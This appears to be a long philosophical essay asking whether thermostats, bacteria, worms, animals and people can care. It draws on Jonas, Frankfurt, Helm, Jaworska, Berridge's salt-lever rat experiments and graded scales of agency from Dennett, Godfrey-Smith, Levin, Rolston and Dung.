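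Some behaviour goes directly against survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. Even some strains of *E. coli* make a toxin that kills competing bacteria, which a cell releases by bursting. If an organism's basic goal is to go on existing, these behaviours ought to be malfunctions, yet they are among the things the organisms do most reliably.

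Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for a reply because they allow norms that don't come from survival. An agent may act to relieve a tension that doesn't threaten its existence. A single animal may also contain several self-sustaining networks (metabolic, nervous and social). A smoker's habit, for example, sustains itself while damaging the smoker's lungs. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) likewise traces the development of agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

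This is more realistic, but it weakens the connection with need that made the argument attractive. If the habit has its own norm, then not having a cigarette is bad for the habit, and we have to decide whether it is bad for the smoker too. The salmon is a harder case, because its journey ends the network that is supposed to give it its norms and keeps the next generation going instead. Natural selection explains this easily, since it favours whatever leaves descendants. A defender of Jonas can say that selection explains why salmon have the drive, but that the drive is the salmon's own because the salmon has a life to lose. That may be right, but then needing to survive is a condition for having goals and doesn't tell us what they are.

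### Does Jonas read himself into the cell?

The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected that nothing we can observe in metabolism justifies attributing an inner life to it. On his reading, Jonas projects the experience of striving, which we know from our own case, onto a chemical process. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward go further and call Jonas's approach anthropomorphic and in conflict with science.

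Hverven and Netland find several replies in Jonas's work. He held that science leaves purposes out of its explanations as a matter of method, so it can't have discovered that there are none. He also thought that nobody can consistently deny all purpose, because anyone who argues that purposes don't exist is trying to convince someone. Both points are fair, but they defend only human purposes, so Villalobos and Ward could accept them and still say that cells have none.

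Jonas extended the argument by appealing to evolution. Since humans descend from simpler organisms by small steps, he thought it implausible that purpose appeared suddenly with us, and he traced it back in ever smaller degrees to the beginning of life. Descent does make a sudden leap between apes and humans hard to believe, but it doesn't show that a trait goes all the way back. Backbones also developed by small steps, and bacteria don't have even rudimentary ones.

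He imagined a god who knew the world only as a mathematician would, and argued that this god would follow every particle in an organism and miss that it was alive. He thought we notice life because we are alive ourselves, so he didn't claim to find concern by analysing chemistry. Hverven and Netland stress that, on their reading, this knowledge also comes from meeting other living things. That works well for a dog, whose fear we can see, but less well for a bacterium, which most people will never meet except as a dot under a microscope. Bacterial swimming looked purposeful for decades before anyone asked whether the sugar did the bacterium any good.

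The technical accounts do not need Jonas's appeal to experience, because researchers can check in a laboratory whether a system rebuilds itself and whether its metabolism steers it. These accounts can show that starvation is bad for *E. coli* in the thin sense and that the cell sometimes responds to its own condition, but not that it feels anything.

Hverven and Netland see a remaining problem in Jonas's view that purpose and inwardness come in degrees. He seems to credit an organism with them to the extent that it resembles a human being, which overlooks how other forms of life differ from ours. This also fits badly with the argument from need, since *E. coli* can die as completely as we can, even though it resembles us very little.

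## What does caring involve beyond wanting?

Jonas thought that every living thing is concerned with its own existence. Most philosophers who write about caring start instead with human beings, who want many things but care about only some of them. What distinguishes a person who cares about something from one who merely wants it?

### Wanting to go on wanting

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) describes an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. Someone may want to flick it, and be quite willing to act on the desire, without caring about it at all. This differs from giving the desire a low priority, because she wouldn't mind if it vanished before she moved her hand.

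According to Frankfurt, when we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, at least until we get it. We feel we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we tend to try to revive it if it fades. He calls this a commitment to the desire.

Suppose Ruth's father planted an apple tree, and she wants it to survive. During a busy spring, she realises she hasn't thought about it for weeks. This bothers her, so she goes out to look at it and writes a pruning date in her diary. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the tree, but she would have no such reason to refuse one that removed her interest in a crumb.

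Rousse notes in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* that Frankfurt thinks desire has "no inherent persistence", though a desire may happen to last for years. A person who cares makes her desires last by guiding them. For Frankfurt, caring holds a self together over time in this way, and someone who cared about nothing would play no active part in what she wanted from one month to the next.

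On Frankfurt's account, caring requires desires about one's own desires, an idea he introduced in a 1971 paper on free will. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to move one to act. A *wanton* has desires but no second-order volitions. It does whatever it is most strongly inclined to do, and doesn't mind which of its desires moves it to act. It may still be good at working out how to get what it wants.

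*Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains the distinction with two drug addicts who each want to take a drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so he has lost if he takes the drug. The wanton addict may take the drug just as often, but he can't lose the struggle between his desires because he doesn't care which one wins.

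Frankfurt describes nonhuman animals and small children as "wantonly unreflective", though he calls it intelligent behavior when an insect keeps adjusting its escape as he tries to swat it. But he thinks the insect can't make a decision, because making up one's mind is something a mind does to itself.

Frankfurt's account tells us what to add to a desire to get caring, so it can't turn something without desires into something that cares. A thermostat could store its setting of 20 °C twice, compare the two copies every hour, and restore the setting if one has become corrupted. It would then keep its goal going, as Ruth does. But on Frankfurt's account it would care only if the setting were a desire and the hourly check were a desire for the first one to continue. Nobody who doubts that a thermostat wants a warm room will accept that the check is such a desire.

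Even in people, a desire about a desire may not be enough for caring. Someone might idly want to keep wanting to flick away crumbs, and not care about that either. Adding a third desire about the second doesn't solve the problem, because the third could be idle too. In later papers, Frankfurt answered that the person must be satisfied with the higher desire, meaning that she has no tendency to change it.

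### A pattern of emotions

Bennett Helm thinks this answer makes caring too passive, because it defines caring partly by something that doesn't happen. In *Freedom of the Heart*, he also gives cases in which someone meets Frankfurt's conditions without caring, or cares without meeting them. Someone may wholeheartedly want to be moved by a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, with no inner resistance, and still not really care about them. A parent whose child has rejected him may wish he didn't care so much, but still care. And a housewife of the 1950s may never have considered whether she wanted to run a home, yet take great pride in doing it well.

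In Helm's account, to care about something is to have a pattern of emotions and desires focused on it. Caring about a goal means wanting it, but also being afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when success looks possible, angry at whoever gets in the way, and frustrated by repeated failure.

Ruth worries when a gale is forecast. In the morning the tree is still standing and she is relieved. She is angry when a neighbour suggests felling it to get more light, and if a fungus kills it, she will grieve. She worries about a storm and is angry at a neighbour, but both emotions make sense only because of the tree, which is the *focus* of this pattern of emotions.

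A single emotion doesn't show what someone cares about. If Ruth had worried about the gale but felt nothing when the tree came down, we would suspect that she had been worried about her roof. The pattern must also include what she would feel in situations that never arise, so Ruth can care about the tree through twenty calm years in which she hardly thinks of it. She doesn't need to feel the right thing every time, since Helm allows a good deal of ambivalence as long as her emotions and desires mostly fit together.

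The two accounts agree about Ruth but not about Martin, Helm's main example. Martin is an executive who misses his daughter's soccer games and feels no great loss. He thinks he ought to feel one, and resolves to take an interest. He now wants to want to be at the games, but he still has to force himself to go. To care, he would have to look forward to the games, hope for an upset, dread a late rally by the other team, and get angry at a biased referee. Helm thinks he may come to care by acting as if he does until the responses become habitual and he no longer has to intend them.

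Frankfurt could say that Martin isn't yet committed, since part of him still resists. That seems right about Martin, but it doesn't explain the famine case, where no part of me resists. I send a donation because I approve of wanting to, and forget about it by lunchtime. Most people would hesitate to call that caring, and the obvious gap is that news of the famine neither worries nor cheers me.

Helm accepts that his account is circular. An emotion such as fear is a response to something one cares about, and caring consists of such emotions, so neither comes first. The account can still describe Ruth, who already has both, but the circularity makes it less useful for deciding whether simple systems care, because we can't first establish that a creature has fears and then check whether they amount to caring.

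The account also counts too many systems as caring unless we have an independent way to tell what an emotion is. A greenhouse controller might raise an alert when frost is coming, cancel it when the frost has passed, and record a loss when the seedlings die. Its states follow what happens to the seedlings much as Ruth's emotions follow what happens to the tree. If we refuse to call the alert fear, we need a reason, and the most likely one is that the controller doesn't feel anything.

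### Caring without reflection

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska tested Frankfurt's account on people who don't reflect on their own desires. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), she argues that caring doesn't depend on such reflection, because young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has described coming home in tears to her son, who was not quite two. He fetched a box of sticking plasters and put them all over her. He misunderstood what was wrong, and he surely had no view about which of his desires should prevail, but it is hard to deny that he minded her being upset.

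Jaworska accepts that reflection can shape what people care about. According to *Marginal agents*, an essay on her work, she denies only that reflection is essential to caring. She also holds that what people care about is part of who they are, so a threat to it is a threat to their identity.

This matters in a dispute about how to treat people with dementia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that we should follow the wishes people expressed before they developed dementia, even if they now seem to want something else. One of his premises was that such patients can no longer form *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good beyond pleasant experiences. Jaworska (1999) disputes that premise in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*.

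Suppose Ruth is eighty-five and has Alzheimer's disease. She can't say who planted the tree or what sort of person she wants to be. On windy nights she frets until somebody takes her to the window and she sees the tree standing. When a carer talks of cutting it down, she is furious. She still largely shows Helm's pattern, but it is doubtful whether she still has desires about her desires. It seems much more reasonable to give up the requirement of reflection than to say that she has stopped caring about the tree.

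Frankfurt could reply that there are traces of commitment in how Ruth clings to the tree, since he says that our responses to our own desires needn't be especially thoughtful, or even entirely overt. But if clinging is enough, a toddler with a favourite blanket is committed too, and so perhaps is a dog with a bone. Widening the condition to include such cases makes it less useful for separating humans from wantons.

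Someone might also doubt that Ruth's feelings are still about the tree. If any tree outside any window calmed her, we would have to say that she finds trees soothing. For her emotions to be about a particular tree, they must depend in some way on her recognising it as the same one. So even a theory that allows caring without reflection must require a good deal of representation, and it is disputed which creatures have any.

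### What follows for animals

If caring doesn't need reflection, the main reason for denying that animals care is gone. Helm says that dogs and cats do care about things. He calls them *emotional wantons* because they can't care about what they care about. A dog can't be ashamed of caring more about its dinner than about its owner, or set out to change, as Martin does. Helm calls this concern with one's own caring *valuing*, and thinks it is what distinguishes persons.

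*Five Theses About Caring* also holds that some animals can care, though it treats caring as a psychological state that we can't reduce to emotion, belief or desire. That would avoid Helm's circle, but it would give us less guidance on how to recognise caring.

The argument from children removes only one requirement for caring, so it doesn't extend to every animal. Jane Goodall reported that Flint, a young chimpanzee at Gombe in Tanzania, stopped eating after his mother's death and died within a month. He had stayed close to her for years and become distressed when she left him behind, so his grief was one of several responses that all concerned her. He was also unusually dependent on her, which may account for some of this. A rabbit that freezes when a hawk passes over and resumes eating when it has gone is harder to classify. Its fear and relief may both be focused on its own safety, or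 it may just respond to each hawk separately.

Helm doesn't say how many emotions make a pattern, and there is probably no good way to choose a number. A creature with only fear and relief would only barely meet his description. Such borderline cases lie among animals whose nervous systems can support something like emotion, far above the thermostat.

### Having something to lose

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland remarked that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was explaining why they couldn't understand language. His paper, *Understanding Natural Language*, examines what it takes to follow an ordinary story, and one of its examples is a fable by Aesop.

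In a fable Haugeland discusses, a snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. After the snake does more harm, the farmer brings it food and proposes that they forgive and forget. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son, nor the snake its tail. To get the point, a reader has to see why gifts can't settle the matter. Haugeland thought that no store of facts about snakes, farmers and revenge would be enough for this, because the point depends on what such losses mean to those who suffer them. He argued that things like guilt, achievement or death can matter only to a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts through time, and so only such a being can really understand what it reads.

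The weak step in Haugeland's argument is the move from understanding that a loss matters to somebody to having losses that matter to oneself. Readers can understand the farmer and the snake without having a child or a tail to lose. Haugeland could reply that these readers have lost other things. But it is at least possible that someone could learn how grief works without ever grieving, as a doctor born unable to feel pain could learn a great deal about pain.

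Language models can now explain the moral of the fable well. A defender of Haugeland can reply that explaining a moral isn't the same as understanding it. The defender should then say what a reader who understands can do that a language model can't, or accept that the claim is not about ability.

*Does anything matter to an LLM?*, a talk abstract, makes a similar argument in more basic terms. Words mean something only if there is a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong, and that difference requires an agent that can succeed or fail. So to find out whether a language model means what it produces, we should ask whether it cares about the consequences.

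This version requires less than Haugeland's, since a bacterium can succeed or fail at staying alive but plainly doesn't care about who it is. Having something to lose may be necessary for caring about it, but doesn't seem to be enough.

### Does caring have to be felt?

Ruth still cares about her tree when she is asleep, so caring can't be a constant feeling. The question is then whether a creature that never felt anything could care.

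Helm has to deny that something with no capacity for feeling could care, because he understands emotions as feelings that evaluate. Frankfurt's account leaves more room for the possibility, since he regards love as essentially a matter of the will, made up of desires, intentions and commitments. His definition of caring mentions no pleasure or distress beyond the sense of having lapsed. A severely depressed mother may feel nothing for her son and still get up every morning to make his breakfast, and it would be unfair to say she doesn't care about him. But she would probably be frightened if he ran into the road, and her numbness may itself distress her, so she isn't an example of caring without the capacity to feel.

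Neuroscientists have found that wanting something and enjoying it are more separate than most people would expect. Much of the evidence comes from Kent Berridge, who studies rats' reactions to tastes. When an experimenter squirts sugar water into a rat's mouth, the rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. When the liquid is bitter, the rat gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make similar faces. Berridge counts these movements in slow-motion video and treats the counts as a measure of how much the rat likes the taste.

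He and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they reacted normally to sugar. At the time, many scientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, these rats should have got less pleasure from the sugar.

Other ways of changing dopamine have led to the same conclusion. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, animals with raised dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet rewards, eat more, and work harder for food. Blocking dopamine has the opposite effects. Neither change reliably alters the reactions used to measure liking.

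Dopamine affects what Berridge calls *incentive salience*, the quality that makes a reward or a sign of it attractive and hard to ignore. He also calls this quality "wanting", in quotation marks. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes his warning that "wanting" differs from wanting in the ordinary sense and needs no conscious goal. For example, a smoker who has decided to quit may still keep noticing a lighter on the table.

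### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether a rat could suddenly want something it had only ever found disgusting. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

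After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage. None of the rats had ever been in that state. The next day, the levers came out again without any liquid, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they kept ignoring the third. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

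A rat that judged the lever only by its past results would have kept away. It had to combine its memory that this lever meant saltiness with the present state of its body. Robinson and Berridge describe this with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the value learned in the past, $\kappa$ depends on the state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. Ignore that last term, and suppose the rat has learned a value of −2 for the salt lever. In the normal state $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the value stays at −2. If the shortage raises $\kappa$ to about 150, the logarithm is about 5 and the value becomes +3. The state has to add to the learned value, because multiplying −2 by a positive number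 could never make it positive.

Taken literally, though, the equation would also raise the third lever's value from 0 to 5, and the rats ignored that lever. So $\kappa$ must apply only to what the rat remembers as salty, and the equation doesn't explain how.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) offers a different model, in which a drive tracks how far the body is from its set point. In models of this kind, an outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from a set point of 10, and a dose of salt adds 3 to the rat's level. For a rat at 6, the drive falls from 16 to 1, a reward of 15. For a rat already at 10, it rises from 0 to 9, a reward of −9. The value of the dose therefore depends on the rat's condition without a separate factor. To explain the lever, the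 model would also have to include the rat's memory of which taste the lever predicts.

Dopamine's part in this is less certain than it looked in 2013. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the shortage together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors there did not affect salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. Perhaps the response to a learned salt cue depends on this dopamine even though the appetite for salt doesn't.

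What the rats could work out was also limited. In earlier experiments, rats with a new salt shortage had to taste salt again before they would repeat actions that had previously earned it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats succeeded because they had a distinctive object to be drawn to. That makes the result look more like a sudden attraction to a metal object than a plan to get salt.

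### Unliked and unfelt

The salt experiment shows that an animal can want something it has never liked before. People sometimes cite it as proof that an animal can want what it doesn't like, but the rats' liking rose along with their wanting. More than 80% of them also made liking reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt in their new state, and when they did taste it, they reacted with apparent pleasure. The dopamine experiments are better evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately.

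Even a complete separation of wanting from pleasure wouldn't show that wanting can occur without any feeling. A craving for something one no longer enjoys can be intensely unpleasant. A rat with raised dopamine may get no more pleasure from sugar than other rats do, yet feel a stronger urge to reach it.

The measure of liking has a similar gap. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats whose brainstems they had disconnected from the rest of the brain still stuck out their tongues at sugar and gaped at bitter liquids. Either a brainstem can feel pleasure by itself, or these movements can occur without pleasure. This is another reason Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. In intact animals the reactions probably do accompany pleasure, but nobody has a way to check.

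People can report how they feel. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces at volunteers too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, but reported no difference in how they felt. If this is right, something can make a person want a drink more without the person feeling any change. The wanting itself may still have been felt, since these people knew they were thirsty.

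Even if someone found a wholly unfelt want, it might not amount to caring, because incentive salience is the kind of wanting that Frankfurt and Helm distinguish from caring. It attaches to whatever cue is present and changes with the state of the body. The rats did nothing to maintain their interest in the lever, and we have no reason to think they would have missed that interest if it had faded. The unwilling addict may find the drug overwhelmingly attractive, but he cares about giving it up.

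Showing that caring can be unfelt would require something like Ruth's whole pattern, over years, in a creature that we knew felt nothing. Ruth's sister might protect the tree, plan around it and refuse the pill without ever feeling worry or relief. Frankfurt's definition seems to count this as caring, but many people would say that she is devoted to the tree in practice and that nothing matters to her. Measuring dopamine won't settle which description is better, and how much unfelt desires matter morally is a separate question.

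### Thermostats, bacteria and worms

Measured against these requirements, the three simple cases come out as follows.

| What caring might require | Thermostat | *E. coli* | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting one's desire to persist (Frankfurt) | Lacks it | Lacks it | No evidence of it |
| Emotions with one focus over time (Helm, Jaworska) | Lacks them | Lacks them | Has lasting states such as hunger, but none known to follow one thing through danger, safety and loss |
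| Something of one's own to lose | Lacks it | Has it, in the thin biological sense | Has it, in the same sense |
| Caring about who one is (Haugeland) | Lacks it | Lacks it | No evidence of it |
| Cues whose pull depends on the body's state (Berridge) | Lacks them | May have a simple version, where metabolism affects its swimming | May have them |
| A capacity for felt valence | Lacks it, on the usual assumption | Lacks it, on the usual assumption | Disputed |

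State-dependent cues are the feature that the worm most plausibly has. In 2016, Dipon Ghosh and colleagues reported that worms deprived of food were more likely to cross a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which can dry them out, to reach an attractive smell. However, the researchers traced much of the change to a weaker response to the danger, so hunger may have made the worms bolder without making the smell more attractive. In an experiment closer to the one with the salt lever, researchers would teach worms that a smell predicts something harmful, put them for the first time in a state in which they needed that harmful thing, and test whether they approached the smell when they next encountered it.

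## Is there a scale from thermostats to humans?

*C. elegans* has more of these features than a thermostat and fewer than a human being, so all three could be placed on one scale by how many they have. The 1943 classification ranked predictions by their order, and Frankfurt's desires about desires suggest a way to rank creatures that have desires. Other writers have proposed scales that cover most of the range from microbes to people. These scales don't all measure the same thing, and only some measure anything to do with caring.

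### Four kinds of creature

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, ranks creatures by how they arrive at good moves. He calls this ranking the Tower of Generate-and-Test because at every level something generates options and something eliminates the bad ones.

Suppose a red berry is poisonous. *Darwinian creatures* that eat it die, and after many generations most survivors avoid red berries. A *Skinnerian creature*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, eats one, gets ill and avoids them afterwards. A *Popperian creature* works out from what it already knows that the berry would probably make it ill. This lets its hypotheses "die in our stead", as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, but it needs an internal model of the world with enough information to reject the worst options. A *Gregorian creature* has read in a book that the berry is poisonous. It is named after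 the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a well-designed tool makes its user more intelligent and counted words among the most important tools.

The tower explains more about where good moves come from than about what makes them good. Dennett's Skinnerian creatures have "wired-in reinforcers" that happen to favour actions that are good for them. He imagines other creatures whose behaviour also changes during their lives, but which have no way to favour the better options. So the step up to Skinnerian creatures adds something like valuing, because the creature now has its own test of success, whereas before the only test was survival. The next two steps let it apply the test earlier and to better options, but they needn't give it anything new to want. For example, a person who uses a map to find a bakery may not want bread any more than a rat that found it by trial and error.

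### Where the tower branches

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, compares the tower with experimental findings on what animals can learn. He adds *Humean creatures*, which learn that one event predicts another (*classical conditioning*), as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Skinnerian creatures learn from the consequences of their own actions (*instrumental conditioning*).

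Godfrey-Smith argues that an animal could be capable of classical conditioning yet completely blind to reward. If he is right, an animal can learn a good deal about the world without valuing any of it. For example, it might learn that a smell comes before food, and begin its feeding movements at the smell, without registering that anything had gone well. If the same animal bumps into a lever and food arrives, it may expect food the next time the lever goes down, but that expectation doesn't make it press. An animal that goes back and presses again must register how its action turned out in a way that changes what it does later.

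A 2013 review, on which Godfrey-Smith relies, found reports of classical conditioning in a very wide range of animals, including *C. elegans*. It found instrumental conditioning in far fewer, including bees, crabs and crickets but not spiders, wasps or worms. Taken at face value, the review implies that every animal capable of instrumental conditioning is also capable of classical conditioning, as we would expect from a tower.

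He warns that the absence of a report is weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Worms, for example, learn to avoid food that has made them ill, but it is hard to say which kind of learning this is. He also didn't know whether anyone had tested box jellyfish. In 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that these animals, which have no central brain, learn to avoid obstacles after bumping into them.

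Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower probably gives way to separate branches above the Skinnerian floor. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes will choose the larger of two new ones, so they can apply an abstract relation. A different ability is recognizing that one could cause something one has only watched happen. For example, an animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch might go and shake the branch itself. Two-year-old children passed a test of this ability, but New Caledonian crows did not. Learning from others is another branch, and many animals do it without being able to test their plans in their heads. *Some different ways to think* proposes a further way to order the same animals, using a framework as broad as Dennett's but based on the development of inner representation.

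### A threshold in learning

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a threshold rather than a scale, and they propose a capacity they call *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this capacity can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, connect events across a gap in time, build on what it has already learned, and revise the value it gives things when circumstances change. What it could learn is practically open-ended. They argue that any animal that can do all this has at least minimal consciousness. They find evidence of the capacity in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. *C. elegans*, as far as they could tell, learns only in more limited ways.

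This proposal is closer to caring than the tower is, because it requires an animal to be able to change what something is worth to it. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment that illustrates how subtle such changes can be. Rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime flavours. Some then got unsweetened lime, and others got sweetened lime. The rats that had tasted unsweetened lime later preferred orange more strongly. It was as though they had worked out that the sugar must have gone with the orange, and they valued orange more without having tasted it again.

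Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness, but they don't claim that consciousness consists in learning. An animal without the marker might still feel something, just as someone can have an infection without a fever. It is also unclear how well a marker chosen for animals works in other systems. Programmers could write software to pass each of the learning tests, and few people would conclude from the results alone that the software felt anything.

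### How far a goal reaches

The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. He calls the limit of these goals in space and time the system's *cognitive light cone*, borrowing from physics, where a light cone marks out which events can affect one another. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, extends this idea to care and gives three examples. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar concentration right around it, with a little memory and prediction. A dog has wider concerns, but it probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. Humans can have goals that extend beyond their own deaths.

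Doctor and colleagues define *stress* as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state, *care* as concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* as the degree of ability to find that relief. A system's care light cone contains the states it cares about, and its physical light cone contains the states it could reach. Each can include states that the other doesn't. For example, a man may care about a son who has emigrated and whom he will never see again, but not about the far side of the car park, which he could easily reach.

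On these definitions, the bedroom thermostat had 2.5 °C of stress at 02:36 and was working to relieve it. Its cone is tiny, but bigger devices have bigger cones. A controller that ran the heating in offices in five countries would seem to outrank the dog in space, and one that kept a seed store at −18 °C for a hundred years would seem to outrank it in time.

A defender could say that the seed store's controller has only a very short-term goal, keeping the room cold now, which it happens to pursue for a hundred years. This seems right, but the defender then has to distinguish the controller from a parent who gets a child through one day at a time for eighteen years. We wouldn't want to say that this parent's care extends only to the end of each day. Doctor and colleagues speak of goals that a system can represent as well as work towards, so perhaps the difference is that the parent represents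 the child's future, while the controller represents only the present temperature. The size of the cone then depends on what a system represents, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a simple system.

They also claim that a system necessarily enlarges its cone when it makes relieving others' stress one of its main goals. The most ambitious case is the Bodhisattva's vow to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. The step requires only that sensors which used to monitor the system's own state start to monitor the states of others. But if a thermostat is connected to a second sensor and heater in the flat next door, its goals reach further, because they now include keeping another room at its set point, yet it has no more sympathy for the neighbours than before.

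The light cone is quite a good measure of minimal caring for comparing very different systems. It measures how far a system's goals extend, but not how much they matter to it. Someone who mildly hopes that people will one day live near another star has a much larger cone than someone sitting with a dying friend, who cares more, but about what happens in one room over a few days.

### Who the caring is for

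In *Care on Earth*, Rolston (2010) describes the history of life as a widening of the circle of those a creature acts for. It begins with self-defence, and he takes even skin and bark as signs of it. He describes *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that bends away when something irritates it. If that doesn't work, it reverses its cilia to drive the water off, then withdraws into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. It remembers none of this the next time. Rolston still calls the behaviour intelligent and caring at a low level, because the organism tries one remedy after another until something works.

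The circle then expands to include offspring and kin. A female grizzly bear is no healthier for having cubs, so by having them she defends something larger than herself. In humans, the circle grows to include the tribe, the nation, ideals such as democracy, and eventually strangers, as in the story of the Good Samaritan. Rolston remarks that people who have never been to Uganda can care about poor Ugandans, but chimpanzees can't, even if they meet some at the edge of their forest.

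Rolston's account handles the salmon better than Jonas's does, because it counts the next generation among the things an organism defends. But natural selection can explain why a salmon swims upriver even if the salmon doesn't care about its species. Rolston knows that he is stretching the word "care". He denies that genes can care, and asks when in evolutionary history caring stops being a metaphor. He thinks nobody will deny that animals care in the "proper" sense once they have felt experience and can evaluate the world.

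But being able to feel doesn't make an organism's activity benefit more than the organism itself. An oak packs each acorn with food for the seedling, which benefits the next generation. A sea turtle buries her eggs and leaves, but she can probably suffer. The oak ranks at least as high as the turtle by who benefits, but far lower by whether anything feels good or bad to it.

### Five scores instead of one

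Dung describes agency as a profile along five dimensions instead of a single scale. *Goal-directedness* is minimal if a system seeks or keeps certain states despite disturbance, and high if it also has the kind of control that rats showed when they pressed less for spoiled food. *Autonomy* is minimal if a system starts its own behaviour, and high if it also relies largely on learning and can acquire new goals. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without help. *Planning* requires at least that a system has learned to value some things as means to others, and it increases with how far ahead the system can plan. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which Dung takes to involve having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

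The table applies these criteria to the cases that recur in the debate. E marks entries that rest mainly on experiments, observation or knowledge of how the thing is built. J marks entries that rest mainly on judgement, including those where nobody has found an ability and it seems likely to be absent.

| Dimension | Thermostat with heater | *E. coli* | *C. elegans* | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
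| Goal-directedness | Minimal (J) | Minimal (E) | Minimal (E) | High (E) | High (E) |
| Autonomy | Minimal (J) | Minimal (E) | Minimal, with some learning (E) | High (J) | High (E) |
| Efficacy | High (J) | High (E) | High (E) | High (E) | Usually high (E) |
| Planning | None (E) | None (J) | None (J) | At least minimal (J) | High (E) |
| Intentionality | None (E) | None (J) | None (J) | Perhaps some beliefs (J) | High (E) |

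The thermostat scores high for efficacy because, if we count the heater as part of it, it changes the temperature of a real room without anyone's help. People with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move only their eyes, lack efficacy on Dung's account. So a thermostat scores higher on this dimension than a person who may care very much about what happens to her family.

A profile allows us to say that one system is more of an agent than another only under a strict condition. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on dimension $i$, then

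$$A \succ B \iff a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \text{ and } a_j > b_j \text{ for some } j$$

By this rule, the human in the table ranks above the rat, and the rat above the worm. A program that plays video games may not fit in this ranking. It ranks above the worm in planning because it can learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. But it acts only in a virtual world, so it ranks below the worm in efficacy, and neither is more of an agent overall.

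The thermostat and *E. coli* get the same scores. Finer scoring might separate them, but these dimensions leave out the difference that mattered most to Jonas, which is that a bacterium that fails may cease to exist. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of the account and doesn't want the account to depend on what a system is made of or how it originated, which makes the profile useful for comparing animals with machines. To cover caring, the profile would need at least two more dimensions, one for the system's own stake and one for felt valence. The evidence about simple systems is weakest on these two.

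### Does complexity do the work?

In nearly all these schemes, the creatures near the top are also the more complex ones. Rolston says complexity is "feeding" caring. A partly orderly, partly unpredictable environment favors organisms that pay attention and weigh things up. This requires more complicated bodies and brains, in which more can go right or wrong. That may well be how caring evolved, but it doesn't follow that caring consists in being complex, and Rolston himself calls the weather a very complex system.

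"The thermostat is too simple to care" can still be a good argument if, as jackmastermind allows, it refers to some particular property that only complex things have. A simple thing must then lack the property, but a complex thing may lack it too. Similarly, all adult elephants are large, so nothing the size of a mouse is an adult elephant, but a large thing need not be an elephant.

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the bedroom thermostat with ten million transistors, all of them used to make it switch at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C. The new thermostat is far more complex but does the same thing, and there is no reason to think it cares any more about the room. The extra senses of Dennett's enriched thermostat didn't make a cold room any worse for it either.

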